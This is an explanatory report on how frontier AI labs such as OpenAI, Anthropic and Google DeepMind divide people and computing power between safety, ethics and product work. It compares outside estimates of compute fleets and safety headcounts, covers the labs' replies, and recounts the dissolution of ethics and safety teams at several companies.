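# How frontier AI labs divide staff and computing power between safety, ethics and product work

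## What do frontier labs use their people and chips for?

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI, until SpaceX bought it). They all depend on specialised computer chips and on people who know how to build and study these models, and both are scarce. A lab puts some of each into making its models safer and into studying their effects on society. The rest goes into making the models more capable and into building and selling products.

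How labs divide their staff and chips is a fair test of whether they act on their own warnings about danger. Anthropic, for example, has warned that its technology could end civilisation, as Axios noted in *Help wanted* (2026). The test is hard to apply because labs publish little about how they divide either, and they decide what to count in the figures they do give.

### The people

Safety staff are people whose main job is to reduce harm from AI models. Some are researchers who study how models go wrong. They work on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations why it answers as it does) and evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour). A safety researcher might deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw to see whether a colleague's tools can find it.

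The safety staff also includes safeguards engineers and analysts, who try to stop people from misusing a model. In July 2026 Axios counted 32 such openings at Anthropic, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. A typical task is to attack the lab's own model before its release, as someone trying to evade detection would, and then close any gaps they find. The work requires people who know biology or explosives as well as code, and they command high salaries. OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 a year for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

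Ethics staff work on fairness, bias, privacy and social effects, often under the name "responsible AI". To test for bias, they might give a model the same CV hundreds of times, half under a man's name and half under a woman's, and compare the scores. Research on social effects is more like economics. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) studied when people use its Claude models and what they use them for. It found that work questions drop at the weekend and tax questions surge around filing deadlines. An outsider could classify such a study as ethics, policy or even market research.

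Policy staff deal with governments and help write the rules a lab sets for itself. A typical task is drafting the company's comments on a proposed AI law.

Capability researchers try to improve what models can do. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' job postings in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that tracks the technology. They found Anthropic recruiting for a team that builds very realistic simulations in which a model can practise long tasks. This practice uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score.

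Product staff build, run or sell what customers use. Some improve coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Others, called forward deployed engineers, help customer companies fit a model into their daily work. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2026, though openings reflect hiring plans rather than current staff.

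### The chips

"Compute" means the use of AI chips. The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2024, so renting 1,000 of them for a day would have cost about $48,000.

The best-known use is training, in which a lab feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts it until it performs well. The last and largest training run produces the version that the lab releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give a total of about 86 million chip-hours.

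Before the final training run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work and to rehearse so that the final run does not fail. This work costs more than the final run itself. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute together and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). It also concluded that experiments used more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs and inference combined. These numbers rest on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where it draws the line between "research" and "training". The pattern does not seem peculiar to OpenAI, though. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extends the comparison to the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

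A model's final training run can be a poor guide to the total compute used to develop it. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total, including experiments. Because experiments use so much compute, a safety team that wants chips competes mainly with other people's experiments and only occasionally with a final training run.

Labs also run finished models for their own staff. This internal inference used to be small but is growing very fast. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer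 would pay, has been doubling roughly every month. Internal inference is awkward to classify because it is technically the same activity as answering a customer, but its purpose is research.

The remaining use is serving customers. Each time someone asks ChatGPT a question, chips have to run the model to answer it, and OpenAI has around a billion users.

### How much compute each lab has

Labs use different makes of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about two-thirds as many as an H100. The totals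 are estimates of a fleet's theoretical capacity. Epoch does not model how many chips stand idle, so the totals don't show how much work the fleet did, which is measured in chip-hours.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
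| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch makes these estimates by setting a plausible range for every uncertain input, drawing values at random from those ranges many thousands of times and looking at the spread of results. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

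How reliable each row is depends on the data Epoch had, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its capacity in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI rented roughly the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of up to half a year for installation. It divides the power by the watts that each type of chip draws in its server, and adds up the chips. As a check, Epoch also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices and got 1.64 million chips, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 chips from power and 506,000 from spending.

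Anthropic's row is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts that figure to H100-equivalents by assuming that about half of the power fed Trainium2 chips. If the memo is right, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch offers several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year, but cannot say which is right. An Amazon campus in Indiana that almost certainly serves Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total above one million is plausible.

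DeepMind's computing power is even harder to estimate, because Google does not say how many of its chips the lab gets. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents operating. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and that DeepMind has 57% of the other half, which gives it 46% overall, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch admits that the 35% and 57% figures involve "significant guesswork". It describes as "vibe-sy" its corresponding guess about Meta, where the lab shares chips with the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

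Throughout the table, Epoch counts cloud partners' chips differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might raise the total by up to 25% if included. Epoch does count the equivalent chips at Anthropic's cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for them.

OpenAI's growth in computing power is easier to establish than any lab's total. Its compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. Its power capacity grew nine- or tenfold, and better chips account for the rest. OpenAI rounded its starting power figure to 0.2 gigawatts, and because of that rounding alone, the true increase in compute could be anywhere from about 13-fold to 23-fold.

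According to Epoch's spending figures, research and training took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. As OpenAI's compute grew, the split between research and inference became roughly even in 2025, leaving about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. Epoch thinks research and training still took the majority at Anthropic that year.

A parent company may own chips that its lab doesn't use. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, although Google and Meta alone own about a third of it.

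### What counts as a safety share

A safety share is the staff or compute used for safety divided by some total. Readers can interpret the percentage only if they know what both quantities include.

A lab's safety share depends on whether it is measured against the whole company or only research. If a lab has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, and 200 of those researchers work on safety, its safety share is 5% of all staff or 20% of research staff, and both figures are accurate. If a lab splits its chips evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, its safety share of research compute is twice its safety share of all compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a safety share of about 6% of research compute in one sample week. Anthropic also told Axios that it employs "hundreds" of people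 dedicated to safety, but without a total to compare it with, that number could be a large or small share of a company's staff.

The numerator, meaning the staff or compute counted as safety, can change just as easily depending on how work is classified. A newsletter analysis of job adverts, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, puts alignment and interpretability under research, while its safety category covers AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. Using that category to count the people who study whether models can deceive their makers would give the wrong number, and would include some ordinary computer-security engineers. Compute is similarly hard to classify. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out. Screening on that scale takes compute, which a lab could count as safety or as part of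 running its agents.

Dual-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable, is the hardest to classify as safety or product work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product and also safer in at least one respect, since it is more likely to obey when told to leave a file alone or to stop. The same researchers and chip-hours produce both effects, so the staff time and computing power spent on each can't be measured separately.

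A lab needs a rule for counting compute that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic counts it as capability when it serves both equally, and describes its figures as conservative for that reason. A lab with the opposite rule could report a much higher safety share for the same work. A lab can honestly use either rule if it states which one, but figures from labs with different rules aren't comparable.

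### Why the two budgets depend on each other

A safety team with excellent people still can't do its work without chips. For example, to be sure that a training method that keeps a small model honest also works on a large one, the team has to train a large one. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, its biggest model of 2024. A run that takes a month on that many chips would take more than thirteen years on 100.

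Access to chips also helps labs recruit. When Meta set out to hire top researchers in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI points out that nobody outside Meta knows whom it counts as a researcher, or whether the compute includes full training runs.

Plenty of safety work, however, needs little compute. In April 2026 Anthropic described a safety research project that nine Claude agents had carried out on about $18,000 of compute. By the company's measure, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*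 (2026). That seems right, so a lab could give safety a much smaller share of its compute than of its staff without neglecting it. But this is also a convenient argument for a lab that gives safety little of its compute, because safety researchers who cannot get many chips will tend to choose projects that do not need them.

One therefore can't infer how a lab divides its staff budget from how it divides its compute budget, or the reverse, though people sometimes have to try. When Epoch AI estimated what it costs to run OpenAI's models, it had no figure for how staff pay divides between research and operations. It assumed that 40% went to operations because 40% of the compute did, and called the match uncertain.

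Growth also makes a team's share of compute harder to interpret. If an OpenAI team had kept the same number of chips from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, it could have run the same experiments, but its share of the company's compute would have fallen to about one-seventeenth of what it had been.

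## How many people at the labs work on safety?

Two outside counts differ widely. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, found 373 safety staff at four labs in a count published in March 2026. Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated the size of the AI safety field, had earlier estimated that three of those labs had the equivalent of only 85 full-time safety researchers. Neither saw any lab's staff records, and they were not trying to count the same people.

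### The Glass.ai count

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson compared what the labs say about safety with how they staff it. According to the full column, which Mint republished, the labs declined to give her personnel figures, so she asked Glass.ai to investigate.

Glass.ai used software to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 who seemed to do this work full time, about 3.4% of an estimated 11,000 employees or slightly more.

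The definition of safety was broad, covering work to align models with human values, keep them secure and make sure they don't drive users into psychosis. Glass.ai also searched broadly for anyone who might qualify, which Olson describes as giving the companies the benefit of the doubt. It included safety "fellows" on temporary contracts, people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and people who take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who finds a flaw in its systems.

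The 373 includes bug bounty participants. Most people who report flaws for a reward don't work for the company, so they count toward the 373 but not the 11,000. The same may be true of some fellows. Counting them makes the safety share look larger than it is, though Olson doesn't say how many of the 373 belong to either group.

Generic titles probably cause more trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic call researchers and engineers of all kinds "member of technical staff", so the LinkedIn profiles of someone who tests whether a model lies and someone who makes it run faster can look identical. To tell them apart, Glass.ai would need another clue, such as a paper they helped write or a line in a biography. A search like this will miss safety researchers who put nothing online about their work, and it will include engineers who once helped with a safety paper and then went back to making models more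 capable.

These errors can offset each other. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people at a lab have the generic title and 200 of them work on safety. A search finds 60% of the safety staff, which is 120 people, and wrongly includes 3% of the other 1,800, which is 54. The total of 174 is close to the true 200, even though nearly a third of the people counted don't work on safety. If the search wrongly includes 5% instead, the total rises to 210, which is too high. Because most employees don't work on safety, even a low rate of wrong inclusions adds many people to the count.

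Olson warns that public data gives "only a rough approximation" and thinks the analysis probably missed some relevant staff. She doesn't estimate how often Glass.ai missed relevant staff or wrongly included others, so the true number isn't necessarily higher.

People may also leave a safety team long before they update their public profiles. Turnover can be high enough for this to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on long-term risks had left.

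Olson gives a separate figure for only one lab, Anthropic, which had 119 safety staff. The other three had 254 between them. Anthropic had 32% of the safety staff that Glass.ai found, so the share of its employees working on safety was above the four-lab average only if it had fewer than about 3,500 of the four labs' 11,000 employees.

xAI probably accounts for very few of the remaining 254. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two unnamed people who said that xAI's safety team had just two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so Glass.ai's broader definition could have taken in more people. If xAI's total was between 10 and 20, OpenAI and DeepMind had about 240 between them. Olson's column gives no way of dividing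 those 240 between the two.

### A much narrower count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) tries to measure the whole AI safety field, including universities, nonprofits and government bodies. McAleese listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimated the size of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half time count as one. He estimated that the 67 organisations still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs in total, and that a separate list of organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy had about 500.

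His figures for the frontier labs are strikingly low:

| Lab | Glass.ai, March 2026 (people) | McAleese, technical safety, 2025 (FTEs) | McAleese, governance, 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 119 | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | part of 254 | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | part of 254 | 15 | 10 |
| xAI | part of 254 | not listed | not listed |
| Meta | not included | 5 | not listed |

By this count, four of the world's richest AI developers employ 90 of the 604 technical safety workers, or 15%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has 50, more than any lab. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has 31, one more than DeepMind and about twice as many as OpenAI.

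These comparisons are a reason to be suspicious of the lab figures. A small safety nonprofit can list its whole staff on its website, and nearly everyone on the list counts as working on safety. A lab with thousands of employees provides no comparable list, so McAleese had to work out from the outside which of them do safety research.

McAleese included teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability", such as DeepMind's interpretability team. That rule leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. It also seems to leave out most of the people who run a lab's safeguards, since their job is to protect a product and only some of them do research. He didn't apply the rule entirely consistently across organisations, though, because his list includes several small AI security companies whose staff presumably do much the same work as a lab's own security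 team.

McAleese estimated each organisation's size by looking at its team page, LinkedIn, its research output and the names on that research. For the labs, he also used published research agendas. He then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The lab figures are round numbers (5, 15, 30 and 40), which suggests they are rough. A method that relies on published research will also miss people whose work stays inside the company, such as someone who spends a year building an unpublished system to detect deception.

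In the comments, one reader was surprised that Anthropic and DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating them because both labs had grown rapidly, and that a large number of staff who sometimes work on safety could add significantly to the total. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, at least a third more than the figure in the table.

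One reader objected more generally that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 analysis puts the 2016 figure above 100. The reader suggested that McAleese discovers many researchers only years after they start, in which case the true current total is probably 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

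That inference is too strong. Part of the increase comes from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, whereas in 2025 he used each organisation's current size for every year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the figures for earlier years but not the current one. But McAleese also said that he had added organisations he had previously left out, so the 2022 work probably did miss some people. His old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he found 604.

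The same shortcut affects comparisons of growth in safety and capabilities staff. McAleese calculated that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year, and a commenter cited figures suggesting that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers for each capabilities researcher is falling by 7% to 14% a year. But the shortcut makes the early safety numbers too high, so later growth looks slower than it was. The true growth rate for safety could therefore be well above 21%, and it isn't clear that safety is falling behind.

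### Why the two counts differ

Anthropic is the only lab with a separate figure in both counts. Glass.ai counted 119 people there, about three times McAleese's 40. Across all the labs both analysts covered, Glass.ai counted 373 people, including any at xAI, and McAleese counted 85 full-time equivalents.

Correcting McAleese's figures as generously as his critics suggest closes only part of the gap with Glass.ai's count of 373. If he missed as many people as the commenter feared, his 85 technical FTEs become roughly 128 to 170. Adding his 20 governance staff at OpenAI and DeepMind makes 148 to 190. The two counts are about half a year apart, and growth of 21% a year would add around 10% in that time, bringing the total to roughly 160 to 210. At least 160 of Glass.ai's 373 would remain unexplained.

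Most of these are probably people whom Glass.ai counts as safety staff and McAleese doesn't, such as safeguards engineers and analysts, security staff and people who work on users' mental health. Anthropic had 32 safeguards openings in July 2026, which gives some idea of how large this kind of work has become. Fellows, bounty hunters and people whom Glass.ai misclassified also account for some of the difference, but nobody can say how much.

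The choice of unit also affects the count slightly. Someone who spends 60% of the week on safety might count as one person in a headcount but only 0.6 of a full-time equivalent (FTE). McAleese included only full-time teams, so this effect should be small for the labs.

Fortune (2024) used an even narrower definition than his in a report on departures from OpenAI. It used "AGI safety" to mean techniques for ensuring that a future artificial general intelligence does not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI defines such a system as one that can do most economically valuable work. Someone who stops today's chatbots from giving harmful medical advice does useful safety work but would not count under this definition.

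So the Glass.ai figure is the better estimate of how many people at these labs work to reduce harm from AI, while McAleese's is closer to the number who research how to keep advanced AI under control. Even as a count of those researchers, though, McAleese's figure is probably too low. His estimate of 15 at OpenAI is especially hard to believe if, as The Washington Post reports, teams working only on major harms had dozens of members at OpenAI or other rivals.

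### What the labs replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the Glass.ai estimates were too low, but again declined to give other figures. xAI did not respond.

OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. This may well be true, but a growing team can still be a shrinking share of a company. If a lab increases its safety staff from 100 to 150 while its workforce grows from 2,000 to 4,000, the safety share falls from 5% to 3.75%. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and that it had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company".

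Anthropic gave the most detailed answer. It said it had embedded safety across all its key teams and had "not siloed" it into one function, so the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI.

The claim about day jobs is much easier to check than the claim about embedding, because a person either has reducing AI risks as a main job or doesn't, apart from some borderline cases. If Anthropic knows that 119 is materially too low, it must have at least a rough idea of the right number. In July 2026 it told Axios that "hundreds" of its people were dedicated to safety. Taken literally, that means at least 200, or 1.7 times the Glass.ai figure, although some of the difference could be people hired between March and July.

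"Hundreds" could mean 200 people or 900, however. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion over nine months and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, which implies at least 5,000 employees. In a company of 5,000, a safety staff of 200 would be 4% of employees, and a safety staff of 900 would be 18%.

### Does embedding explain the low numbers?

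The reply that safety work is embedded in product teams has a reasonable idea behind it. A lab might prefer that the engineers who design a product think about misuse from the start, rather than have a separate safety department inspect the model just before launch, when changes are expensive and everyone is in a hurry. Such a lab could have a small official safety team and still put a lot of effort into safety.

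Small amounts of embedded safety work would also change the total. Glass.ai left roughly 10,600 employees out of its safety count. If each spent 3.5% of the working week on safety, or about 84 minutes out of 40 hours, their work would add up to another 373 full-time jobs. An engineer who tests new features for misuse could easily spend that long on safety, but someone in payroll is less likely to.

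But almost any company could make the same claim. Under a loose enough definition, an hour of compulsory security training counts as embedded safety work, and so does any dual-purpose work. A lab could double or triple its reported safety staff by broadening the definition slightly, without changing anyone's job.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has made a more extreme version of Anthropic's argument. He responded to claims that xAI's safety team had been dissolved by saying that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news and is not a strong source. He gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies without a massive, independent safety department. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while xAI's team reportedly had two or three for most of 2025. If both companies can say that safety is part of everyone's work, the statement alone isn't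 evidence of which one does more safety work.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. A lab could ask its employees to record how many hours they spend on safety over a few ordinary weeks, then convert the hours to FTEs. It would need to publish its definition of safety work and say how it treated dual-purpose work. It could report work with a direct safety purpose separately from work it would have done anyway to improve the product. If product engineers at Anthropic spent a fifth of their time testing for misuse, the reply that safety work is embedded in product teams would be correct, and the figure of 119 would greatly understate the company's effort.

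Job descriptions and performance reviews would also help show whether safety is part of someone's job. An engineer who has to meet a safety target to earn a promotion has a real safety responsibility. If managers judge that engineer only on how quickly new features reach customers, the engineer is likely to work on safety only in whatever time remains. Records of product teams delaying or changing a launch because of a risk they found themselves would be even more convincing, since they would show staff giving something up for safety.

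None of this would produce a perfect count. The strongest form of the embedded claim is that safety is too much a part of every job to be separated from the rest. If so, there is no true number of safety staff, and a lab that believes this cannot consistently complain that an outside count is too low. Anthropic avoids the contradiction only because it also says that some of its people reduce risks as their day job. Those people can be counted, however much safety work their colleagues also do.

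When safety work is embedded in product teams, it is also unclear who has the authority to object. A full-time safety researcher can spend months on a problem that no product team wants to hear about. Ten engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety add up to one full-time equivalent, but they are unlikely to do the same research, and all ten may report to a manager with a launch date to meet. The labs don't address this problem in their replies, and it would remain even if their numbers were much higher than Glass.ai's.

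Olson takes the labs' refusal to give figures as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim. The refusal is some evidence of this, since a company with an impressive number would normally want to publish it. But as Olson notes, AI firms are secretive about most of their work, including the data they use for training, so their silence about safety staff is weaker evidence than it would be if they were open about their other staff.

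### How much the share depends on the inputs

The 3.4% figure is an uncertain count of safety staff divided by the number of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Plausible changes to either number would change the percentage a lot. In the table below, only the counts of 373 safety staff and 11,000 total employees come from Glass.ai. The other inputs assume that Glass.ai missed half of the true safety staff, that half of the people it counted don't work on safety, and that half of all employees are technical.

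| Safety staff | Share of all 11,000 employees | Share of 5,500 technical staff (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (assumed: half the count) | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 373 (Glass.ai) | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 746 (assumed: double the count) | 6.8% | 13.6% |

Counting twice as many employees as safety staff doubles the safety share, and so does counting half as many employees in total. Doing both quadruples the share, so the same labs can have a safety share of 3.4% or 13.6% without any change in what their employees do. Critics are likely to quote the lower figure and labs the higher one.

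Anthropic's "hundreds" gives some support for doubling the safety count there, but OpenAI and DeepMind have given no comparable figure. The count also wrongly includes some people, such as bug bounty participants who don't work for the labs, and the safety staff it missed would have to outnumber them for doubling to be justified.

Halving the workforce figure is probably too much. Neither Glass.ai's count nor McAleese's separates product engineers from researchers or sales staff, but job advertisements offer a rough check. Epoch AI found that sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. If 30% of existing employees at all four labs did such work, excluding them would leave 7,700 people and a safety share of 4.8%. But the share of openings rose only recently, so the proportion among current staff is probably lower. If it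 were 18%, about 9,000 people would remain and the safety share would be 4.1%.

Getting from there to 5,500 would require thousands more non-technical employees in finance, law, recruitment, policy and administration. Every lab has these departments, but it's hard to believe they are that large. The boundary between technical and non-technical staff is also blurry, because many of the new sales hires, such as forward deployed engineers, are technical.

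If the total includes only technical staff, the safety count should too. Glass.ai's count of 373 may include policy specialists and investigators who don't write code. If one in five is non-technical, removing them leaves 298 and lowers the safety share of an assumed 5,500 technical staff from 6.8% to 5.4%.

McAleese's narrower figure is better for a comparison with research staff alone, because many of the 373 people Glass.ai counted build or operate safeguards and do no research. Dividing all 373 by the number of researchers would exaggerate the safety share. If a quarter of the 11,000 employees, or 2,750 people, are researchers, McAleese's 85 FTEs would be about 3% of them, and 170, the highest correction for undercounting, would be about 6%. Dividing 85 by all employees gives less than 1%, but that compares a narrow group of researchers with staff of every kind.

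For safety staff to make up 10% of all employees, the four labs would need 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai would have had to miss about two out of every three. A search of public profiles could miss that many, especially if many safety researchers have generic titles. The labs could easily prove such an undercount, since they know who works for them.

A low share of safety staff would not show that nearly everyone else is making models more powerful, because the other 96.6% of employees include the people who sell the models, handle customers' complaints and run the offices. Olson calls the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems. But comparing safety with capability research would require a count of capability researchers, which Glass.ai did not provide.

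Headcounts are also a poor measure of how much each person matters. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page set of moral guidelines for its Claude models, and takes this as a sign of how little the company invests in safety. It could equally show that one well-placed employee can influence every conversation a model has. DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize, came largely from a core team of about a dozen people, or 0.3% of a workforce of about 4,000.

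## What happened when labs dissolved or moved their ethics and safety teams?

The history of a named team can help show whether a lab does more or less safety work than it used to, which a headcount from a single date doesn't. It is also easier to interpret than a comparison between labs, because at least the company stays the same.

When a lab dissolves a team, it may lay off the staff or move them to other teams, where some continue the same work and others don't. Or it may rename the team and change little else. News reports tend to use "disbanded" for all of these.

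Suppose a lab dissolves a safety team of 20. If it lays everyone off, it loses 20 full-time equivalents of safety work. If it moves them to product teams, where they spend a third of their time on safety, it loses about 13. If it only renames the team, it loses none. An outside count like Glass.ai's, which relies on public profiles, would probably capture the layoffs but could easily miss the reassignments.

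### Ethics teams at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported on its closure in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. The company laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

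According to Platformer, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told staff that the reorganisation was happening partly because the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He also said the work was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of it would happen inside the product teams.

Microsoft's own figures give some support to that second claim. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. A year later the company reported more than 400, over half of them full time. These figures imply that full-time staff rose from about 120 to more than 200, although Microsoft decided what to count. The layoffs alone would therefore give the wrong impression of the trend in its ethics staffing.

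But the team had limited influence even while it existed. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could hurt artists whose style it copied. The team suggested blocking requests that used living artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting any of the team's suggestions. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the concerns.

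Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

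Google kept the team and placed it under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. In May 2021 Croak told a Wall Street Journal conference that Google planned to double its responsible AI research staff to 200, so it presumably had about 100 at the time. But Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, had resigned that April, and two team members left in 2022 to join Gebru's new research institute.

Google removed the leaders of its ethics team but promised the team more staff, which doesn't fit any of the usual descriptions of a dissolved team. A headcount would have shown two departures followed by growth. But researchers who saw Gebru leave over a paper had good reason to be careful about what they wrote.

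Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019 and broke it up in November 2023, The Information reported. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had already reduced the team to a shell. Meta therefore seems to have laid off part of the team and then reassigned the rest. Without knowing the team's size at each stage, outsiders can't tell whether the layoffs or the reassignments mattered more.

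### What ethics staff say about their own authority

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal power and had to persuade product teams to cooperate.

The study described several obstacles for ethics staff. Product teams organised their work around launches, so they usually saw an ethical objection as a delay. Managers rewarded staff for improving metrics such as feature usage, and ethics staff often had no comparable metric to offer. The companies also reorganised so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues who trusted them and knew how a product worked. People who raised problems took a personal risk, which the study found was greatest for those from marginalised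 backgrounds.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues had found much the same in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), based on interviews with 26 practitioners. Many did ethics work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews. Companies often acted only after bad publicity.

Both studies are small and rely on ethics staff's own accounts. A product manager might describe the same disputes as vague objections that came too late. Still, the finding about reorganisations suggests that moving ethics staff reduces their influence even when nobody loses a job. If that influence depends on personal relationships, they have to rebuild it after every move.

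### OpenAI's long-term safety teams

The largest known loss of safety staff at OpenAI came from resignations. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Daniel Kokotajlo estimated about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and about 16 were left by August 2024, a loss of nearly half within months. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated more on products.

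Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April, so his count depended partly on what he heard from friends who were still there. But the number is plausible. Goldman names ten others who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team. If those ten and Kokotajlo were all among his original 30, only three of the 14 departures are unnamed.

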